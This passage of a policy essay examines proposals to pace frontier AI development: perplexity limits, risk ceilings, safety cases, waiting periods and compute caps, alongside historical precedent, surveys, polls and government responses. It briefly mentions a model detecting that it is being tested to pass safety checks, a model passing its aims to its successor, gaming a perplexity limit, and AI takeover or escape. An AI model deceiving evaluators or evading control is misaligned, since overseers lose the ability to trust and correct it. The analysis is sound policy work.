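A perfect predictor would score 0. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would score 0.69 and have a perplexity of 2, meaning it would be as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test data, though he doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that companies agree not to go beyond a set limit until they can understand and monitor AI systems well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

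He also published the scores of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, measured on part of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. An improvement of 0.02, the width of Pachocki's range, took 11 months at the old rate and takes seven weeks at the new one. This supports the claim that AI progress has accelerated at more than one company, but the faster rate is based on less than a year of data and a single kind of text.

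Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a limit. Mint's *Explained* lists four that Pachocki himself names:

- companies use different test data;
- a score doesn't correspond to any particular useful task;
- letting a model reason in writing makes it far more capable without improving its score;
- nobody knows the lowest possible score, and near that point a small improvement may mean a large gain in intelligence.

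Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, adds that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the logarithms add up to 70 for both. If the first splits the passage into 100 tokens and the second into 140, they score 0.70 and 0.50, so a limit of 0.60 would stop only the second model's developer. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this problem.

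Deliberate cheating is harder to prevent. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives that letter a probability of zero, so it appears far less capable than it is. Auditors would notice this trick, but perhaps not a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues also think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for companies to build an automated AI researcher by improving only the later stages of training. Companies could also save up better pretraining methods until the limit rose, creating an overhang.

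Larsen and colleagues still think the limit would do more good than harm. Publishing perplexity scores seems clearly useful, because it lets outsiders see how fast models are improving even if machines do most of the research. But a limit on perplexity alone would leave too many other ways to make models more capable.

### Risk ceilings and safety cases

A risk ceiling would regulate danger directly, rather than through computing power, waiting times or test scores, which matter only because they are related to danger. In the AI Futures Project's version, several independent assessors with the same access as a company's employees would estimate the chance that the company's work over a coming period would lead to an irreversible catastrophe. The government would require a weighted average of their estimates to stay below a set level.

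The AI Futures Project suggests allowing each company to create about a 1% risk of AI takeover per month. It starts from an illustrative 75% chance of takeover if companies develop AI at full speed, and assumes that regulation could reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. If three companies share that 40% equally over 18 months, each creates a risk of just under 1% a month. The AI Futures Project calls this "enormously high" and compares it with the American limit for catastrophic aircraft failure, which is one in a billion per hour of flight.

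Nobody can measure a 1% chance of catastrophe the way engineers measure the reliability of aircraft parts. Assessors would have to rely heavily on judgment, and companies would press them to judge favourably. An approval system based on safety cases has the same difficulty. A company would have to persuade auditors that a model was safe before training or using it, and stop if it could not. But it might submit impressive test results from a model that could detect that it was being tested.

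### Amodei's steps and principles

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposes three steps. First, each frontier developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, much as some bank supervisors do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. He notes that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance.

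His November essay turns this into five principles for legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they started to train a frontier model or use it internally, and report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and regulators could block unacceptable ones.
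- Every frontier developer would have to accept embedded evaluators.
- A new model with much greater capabilities could not help to improve later models for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. A qualified agency could extend the period.
- Regulators would block models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match.

Amodei doesn't give values for the thresholds. He wants the law to apply only to frontier developers, to let states adopt stricter rules and to leave companies liable for the harm they cause.

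Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article, quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI start-up, who objects that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down, and that big companies would shape the rules to keep others out. The first objection is a good reason to prefer rules that leave officials little discretion, such as a fixed waiting period. Exempting smaller companies partly answers the second, though they would face the rules once they caught up.

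### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done

On 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", and said companies still seemed to lack serious controls to prevent such incidents.

Anthropic went further in November. According to Diario TI, it postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, with more than 100 others to follow, and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has put new frontier releases on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before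 using a new frontier model to make future models more capable. Amodei presents these measures as trials rather than permanent commitments.

OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in the summer after finding that its model Astra was extremely good at hacking. It used the time to tighten security and run more tests. Rodriguez says that the testers then told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. The pause may well have improved security, but it did not produce the evidence of safety needed to justify ending it.

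### How much delay the measures would buy

The AI Futures Project has used its own model of AI progress to estimate the effects of several of these measures. Lifland gives results for two milestones: full automation of AI research, which occurs in the model when an AI system becomes as good as the best human researchers, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work. Larsen and Dean provide the estimate for a compute cap.

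| Measure | Assumptions | Estimated delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | Starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model | About 2 months for full automation of AI research, 3.5–5 months for nearly all white-collar work |
| Waiting period of 14 days | Stays in force throughout the acceleration | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Other research continues | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
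| 15% cap on computing power for capability research | Starts in January 2027 | About a year for an intelligence explosion |

The waiting periods delay the second milestone more because companies would have to wait again with each new generation of models. The six-week delay achieves so little because researchers can keep improving their methods and older models in the meantime, and the training run then benefits from what they have learned.

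Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's 14-day wait between models hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would be needed once self-improvement takes off, which would make the waits add up to 84 days. Even that total overstates the delay, because Anthropic could continue its research with the previous model during each wait. This may explain why Lifland's estimates are only two and four weeks.

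Lifland's figures for the waiting periods are medians of very wide ranges. He also assumes that the 60–90 days would apply to every small improvement, whereas Amodei's rule would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so the real delay could be shorter. But Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low. Larsen and Dean call their figure of one year a rough estimate and say they aren't very confident in any detail of their proposal. All these numbers come from one group and one model, so they are better for comparing the measures than for predicting dates.

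Lifland welcomes the waiting period but wants a longer one, and would still prefer an immediate pause. Larsen and Dean also think a year's delay is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to set up a more durable arrangement such as Plan A or MIRI's ban.

### Compute caps or safety cases

Amodei prefers to block models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety, while Lifland and Westover prefer to cap computing power or impose long waiting periods now.

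The AI Futures Project itself describes the advantages of Amodei's approach. A fixed cap would mostly delay progress while models were still fairly weak, but a delay is more valuable later, when the danger is greater and the models can help with safety research. A cap also treats all companies alike, even if one has caught its model trying to pass its own aims on to its successor. That company should withdraw the model, and a system of safety cases could require it to. Such a system would also reward companies for choosing safer but more expensive designs, such as models that reason only in words people can read.

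Westover replies that nobody knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on loose judgments while companies pressed for approval, so they would probably approve dangerous models. He also points out that using a model is not the only source of danger, since thieves could steal it, or the method for making it, before anyone asked for approval. He compares waiting for a dangerous model to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes might work less well than the driver expects.

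A rule that demanded a convincing safety case would, if applied literally, be stricter than a compute cap. If nobody can make such a case, no dangerous model could get approval, and development would stop. Westover's main objection is therefore a prediction that auditors would give in. The release of Astra lends this prediction some support, though its testers had no power to block the model. Compute caps seem better for the near future because an auditor can find a breach without knowing how to prove a model safe.

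These instruments can be combined. Lifland and Dean (posting as elifland and romeo) judge caps to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally use both. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect later. They note that Evan Hubinger would instead block the internal use of risky models. The AI Futures Project would start with a temporary pause, then move to caps or waiting periods, and add risk ceilings once assessors were ready. The two sides therefore disagree more about what to do before the best final system is workable than about what that system should be.

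### Would slowing down only change the date?

Noah Smith objected in November that slowing AI progress could only postpone an intelligence explosion. If governments halved the pace, he wrote, an explosion might come in 2030 instead of 2028, or in 2037 instead of 2032. He thinks that only a complete halt could prevent one and that a complete halt is impossible. He expects alignment research to fall behind as soon as an explosion begins.

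Smith is right that slowing AI research cannot rule out an intelligence explosion forever, but a delay of a few years can be very valuable. Even if we consider only people alive today, a two-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of catastrophe from 10% to about 8.6%. Slowing only capability research can also give researchers time to develop methods for controlling a dangerous system before anyone builds one.

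Pacing could also slow the explosion itself, which Smith's dates don't account for. If regulators in Chan and colleagues' example prevented software quality from doubling more than once every three months, the nine doublings would take about 29 months instead of 17. By the end, progress would be 1.5 times as fast as at the start instead of 11 times, so safety researchers would have three months to study each doubling rather than two weeks. This works only if companies comply with the limit even when they have the most to gain from breaking it.

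Smith's objection would succeed if nobody used the extra time well. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, which he wants companies to spend on alignment, with outside evaluators confirming the results. Westover would also use the time to develop a science of risk assessment and protect against theft by foreign governments. Lifland expects alignment alone to take many years. Pachocki's idea of tying each limit to a concrete milestone is good because it would show whether a delay had achieved anything.

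If the United States slows AI research alone, it may not have many years before Chinese companies catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't copy American methods, learn from American models or otherwise benefit from following closely. Because slower American progress would give them less to copy, ChinaTalk expects limits on American companies to shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

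If China could maintain on its own the pace the United States would otherwise have kept, the United States could delay its progress by 13 or 14 months in total before China caught up. It could either stop completely for that time or go at half speed for twice as long. This delay is close to the lower end of Amodei's one to two years, but far short of what Lifland considers necessary.

### Why companies don't slow down alone

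A company that slows down alone suffers all the disadvantages, while everyone shares any benefit to safety. As Rodriguez explains, every week of delay gives competitors a chance to release a better model and attract the company's customers, investors and researchers. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety rules have allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protection.

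A company that stopped alone might also achieve very little. Freedom Bunker quotes Amodei as calling his six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the leader is three months ahead and stops for good, the next company could build the same dangerous system three months later. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, the same autumn that Anthropic postponed its next training run.

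Some people think a company should stop even if its competitors don't. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs an extremely good reason to continue. Alexander supports a worldwide pause, but thinks demanding that companies stop unilaterally would make things worse if the pause never came. People would then depend on the companies still competing, and it would help if some of them took alignment seriously. His argument is stronger for safety researchers than for those who make models more capable, since a careful company that stays in the race also pushes its competitors to go faster.

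A limited slowdown by one company can still help others to follow. Westover argues that a company that makes a real sacrifice now is more believable than one that promises to stop when things become dangerous. Verified reports on computing power would also help, because each company could see whether its competitors were really slowing down and respond in kind. But one company that stopped cooperating could restart the race, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can make Google comply. Amodei accepts that self-regulation is not enough for this reason and wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is for aircraft and medicines.

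## What scientists, the public and governments have asked for

Only governments can make a slowdown compulsory, but scientists have sometimes stopped dangerous work without waiting for a law. As an example, AI researchers most often cite the pause in genetic engineering that biologists called in 1974 and ended the next year at the Asilomar conference centre in California.

### The recombinant-DNA moratorium

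In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, which can cause tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues warned him that the bacteria might escape, and he put the experiment off. In July 1974, he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold back from two kinds of experiment, and the rest of genetics research carried on. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside cells.

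The moratorium lasted about seven months, and nobody seems to have broken it. In February 1975, some 150 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar and agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated danger. Riskier experiments needed better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. A few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous germs, stayed off limits. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, turned these terms into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as the feared accidents did not happen.

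This was precaution of the fine-grained kind Kurzweil described, and it shows that scientists can stop before anyone has been hurt. But the biologists had several advantages that AI researchers lack. They could name the dangerous experiments in advance, whereas one training run may improve both a model's medical knowledge and its hacking ability. Most of them worked with public money, which a funder could withdraw. They could also weaken their bacteria without spoiling the research, while a model too weak to do harm is usually too weak to be worth studying. Finally, a biologist who waited seven months lost little more than the chance to publish first, whereas a leading AI company could lose its whole lead in that time.

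### From a sceptical panel to a request for brakes

In 2008–09, the main scientific society for AI, now called the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), asked a panel of researchers to consider the field's long-term future. They met at Asilomar too, deliberately copying the biologists. Most were sceptical that an intelligence explosion would happen or that people would lose control of AI on a large scale. The panel still favoured a mild form of research prioritisation, since it thought more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems was worth doing.

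The Future of Life Institute organised an open letter in January 2015 whose signatories gave the same answer more firmly. They recommended "expanded research" on making AI "robust and beneficial". More than 8,000 people eventually signed, including Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, and Yann LeCun. Nobody who signed had to stop doing anything, which probably made it easier for people who disagreed about the danger to sign the same letter.

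The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 was the first of these statements to favour precaution. Its signatories asked all laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause. According to the institute's *FLI Open Letters*, the letter had 31,810 signatories. No leading company paused. Two months later, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Supporters of either precaution or research prioritisation could accept that statement because it mentions no particular measure.

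The Statement on Superintelligence, launched on 22 October 2025, is stricter than the 2023 letter because it has no end date. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". It had 32,214 signatories soon after the launch (thezvi, *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*) and later more than 50,000 (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter 65*). Among the first to sign were Bengio, Hinton and five Nobel laureates, along with Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The idea therefore appeals to people who agree about little else. The total is weaker evidence about expert opinion, because signatories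 of an open letter choose themselves.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of frontier developers wrote that their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. On launch day, 28 July, akrolsmir (2026) recorded 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The website showed 1,171 a day later, and Willison (2026) found 1,324 on 2 August. The signatories include Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Thinking Machines' chief scientist John Schulman.

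These employees asked for the means to slow AI development but didn't say when to use them. As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, they did not ask anyone to slow down. Their statement therefore doesn't fit any of the three answers. It would make precaution possible later, and someone who doubts that an explosion is coming could still sign it. The companies didn't give a date either. According to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, OpenAI said the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", and Anthropic agreed that the tools were needed. Schulman wanted the companies to start designing the tools without waiting for the government.

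The clearest difference from 1974 is that the employees who signed in July went on with their research while asking a government to prepare the means of restraining it. Berg and his co-signatories had given up their own experiments first and then asked others to join them. The employees had a reason to continue, since a company that stops alone mostly helps its competitors, but they gave up much less than Berg's group did.

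In March 2026, unions, churches and campaigners endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement about keeping people in charge of AI. Its supporters include the technology institute of the American trade union federation AFL-CIO, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. In July, more than 200 economists, AI researchers, executives and Nobel laureates asked governments and businesses to prepare immediately for a change that could exceed the Industrial Revolution, according to CMS's *'We Must Act Now'* (2026). They asked for stronger institutions rather than slower research.

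### Surveys of experts

Surveys are a better guide to what AI researchers think than open letters, because the surveyors choose whom to ask. AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed people who publish at the leading AI conferences. It asked whether society should prioritise AI safety research more or less than it does now, on a five-point scale from "much less" to "much more". It defined this research as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI rather than at improving its capabilities.

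| Year of survey | Responses | Response rate | Want safety research to have more or much more priority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 49% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 70% |

The low response rates matter if people worried about AI were more likely to reply. If only half of those who ignored the 2023 survey would have wanted more priority for safety, the share among everyone AI Impacts contacted would be about 53% instead of 70%, still a narrow majority. The question also leaves out what more safety research would cost, and a researcher can want more of it but oppose taking the money from her own project.

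Researchers were much less united about speed. The 2023 survey asked which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change affected all projects equally. About 35% chose slower progress, 38% faster and 27% the current speed. Between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. So the field broadly supported research prioritisation but was divided between precaution and promotion. Researchers answered before companies automated a substantial part of their research, and opinions may have changed since.

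A newer survey covers people who work on national security, including former under-secretaries and retired senior officers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that for a majority of them, the risk of an AI catastrophe had reached or passed the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership. One would expect this group to care about the race with China. But the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, supported the survey, and the respondents were selected for their expertise, so they don't represent the whole profession.

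### What the polls show

In a poll of 2,140 American adults, 64% said AI in the United States was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The AP-NORC Center at the University of Chicago conducted the poll on 24–28 September 2026, using a panel recruited by random sampling. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

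The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked adults what American AI companies should do and gave them four options. It found that 30% wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. El Balad's Arabic report on the same poll, *استطلاع*, adds that 14% wanted them to keep the present pace and 5% wanted them to speed up.

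Public support for caution predates the summer's incidents. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* found that eight in ten of 1,001 registered voters preferred developing AI carefully to developing it rapidly to keep the country ahead of rivals like China. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* describes a similar result from a 2023 poll of 1,001 Americans, which YouGov conducted for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank.

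| Poll | What people were choosing between | Slower or more careful | As now | Faster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Policy Institute, 2023 | Slowing down or speeding up | 72% | – | 8% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | A careful approach or rapid advancement | 80% | Not offered | 20% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Too fast, about right or too slow | 64% | 27% | 8% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Stopping, slowing, continuing or speeding up | 77% | 14% | 5% |

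Four pollsters asked different questions and all found large majorities for caution, so the result can't be an accident of one sample. The exact percentages are less informative, because hardly anyone objects to being "careful" and Quinnipiac attached a good reason, evaluating safety, to its two cautious answers. Wording can also change how worried people appear. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In an October poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos, only 33% called extinction a "high risk", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. These results are compatible, because someone can be somewhat concerned about a risk she considers low.

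The polls also don't show what people want to slow down. None of these questions mentioned AI systems that do AI research, and a truck driver who thinks AI is moving too fast may be thinking of driverless trucks. More people in the Quinnipiac poll worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33%). *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a more relevant study, in which more than half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

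Among particular policies, outside checks have the strongest support. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% of respondents would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important goal for the government, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that only about half said this of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China.

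But many people want both to be cautious and to stay ahead of China. El Balad reports that 81% would put safety before staying ahead, while 69% think it important to keep competing with China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a poll of 2,051 adults in mid-September, also found that Americans want to slow AI without stopping it, and to stay ahead of China. A government can't always do both. A poll would be more useful if it asked whether the United States should slow down for a year even if China carried on, but respondents would need to know a lot to answer that sensibly.

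These majorities also don't easily turn into votes. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) notes that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decide their choice. All these polls are American, so they don't show what people in China, Europe or India would accept.

### What governments have answered

The American government has chosen promotion. At a summit in India in February 2026, its delegation called for "the rejection of global governance" of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) recalled that Vice President Vance had tried a year earlier to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity". After the Hugging Face attack, President Trump still rejected any significant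 slowdown.

On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. (The title is misleading. On the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the accord concerns today's models as well as the systems that the 2025 statement would ban.) Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks that each company should set up:

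- controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that faults get fixed.

The accord is voluntary. Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* reports that Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories accept that it "may make sense" to turn the measures into law one day. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, notes that it provides for no government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting companies police themselves, which seems fair. An honest audit could catch a badly contained model, so the accord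 may reduce accidents, but none of its four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models or how much of the research it may hand over to them. The accord also relies on the leaders of AI companies, in whom 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust.

Some American politicians want more. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September, the legislators who led the drafting of three state laws on frontier AI called the models' recent behaviour a "warning shot". They wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They too turned to the companies, asking them to work together on it, presumably because no state can pace an industry that spans the country and competes abroad.

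China's government has asked for international rules on AI, but it has not asked for frontier development to slow down. In July 2025 it published an action plan for global AI governance and proposed a new international organisation. The plan aims to control the risks of AI and to give poorer countries more access to it. Several prominent Chinese scientists, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, have signed the Statement on Superintelligence, but they don't speak for the government. Chinese officials have reason to be wary of limits on the pace of development, because a rule that froze the current ranking would keep American companies ahead.

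The European Union has gone further in law than either. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. But like the American accord, it doesn't limit the speed of research.

### Who should decide

Some disagreements about an intelligence explosion are factual, and experts could settle them, at least in principle, where opinion polls could not. Experts can measure how fast AI research is accelerating, find out whether a test would reveal an AI's hidden aim, and estimate how long a rival would need to catch up.

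Expertise doesn't show how much risk is acceptable. The AI Futures Project would let each company create about a 1% risk of AI takeover a month. Good assessors might one day tell us whether a company is below that level, but knowing how neural networks work doesn't qualify anyone to decide that 1% is tolerable. Nor does it qualify anyone to decide how long a delay is worthwhile, which depends partly on whose lives count. These choices need some form of public consent because they affect other people's lives.

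The biologists at Asilomar were criticised for missing this. They discussed laboratory safety but mostly left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering living things, and the public had no part in the decision. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier kinds of recombinant-DNA research in the city, which includes Harvard and MIT, and appointed a board of residents who were not specialists in the field. After months of hearing evidence, the board recommended that the research go ahead with some extra safeguards, and the council agreed. Unlike people answering a poll, the residents had time to consider the question and heard witnesses who disagreed with each other, so they could reach a decision without becoming biologists.

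The 2025 statement's two conditions sensibly leave scientists to judge whether superintelligence can be safe and the public to decide whether to have it. But nobody has said how large a "broad" consensus must be, or whose buy-in counts. The ban might never end if every prominent sceptic had a veto, and it might end too soon if most of the experts worked for the AI companies.

Scientists at AI companies are especially hard to replace as sources because they see the newest models months before anyone else. Many also own shares whose value depends on those models, but this financial interest doesn't always favour the same message. Reassurance protects sales, a dramatic warning can advertise how powerful a product is, and strict rules may keep out smaller competitors. It would therefore be a mistake to trust their warnings just because they are insiders, or to dismiss them as marketing.

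A claim is easier to judge if we know what the person making it stands to lose. Berg and his co-authors gave up their own experiments in their letter. Those who signed *Pacing the Frontier* by name perhaps lost some goodwill at work, but a slowdown that applied to everyone would leave their employers in the lead. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed the White House accord on self-policing. HR NEWS reports that he and his wife have also given $25 million to a political network modelled on one that spends against candidates who oppose an industry's preferred rules. The campaign for tougher rules also has wealthy donors, whose motives deserve the same scrutiny.

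A better arrangement would keep the scientists' evidence but leave the decision to an elected legislature. Companies would have to give outside evaluators their data, the evaluators would disclose any money they receive from the industry, and the legislature would set in advance the level of risk that triggers a restriction. If the law expired after a few years, voters would get another say. Most of the people at risk would still have no say, because an American law would have the consent only of Americans, while a system that escaped control would also endanger people in other countries.
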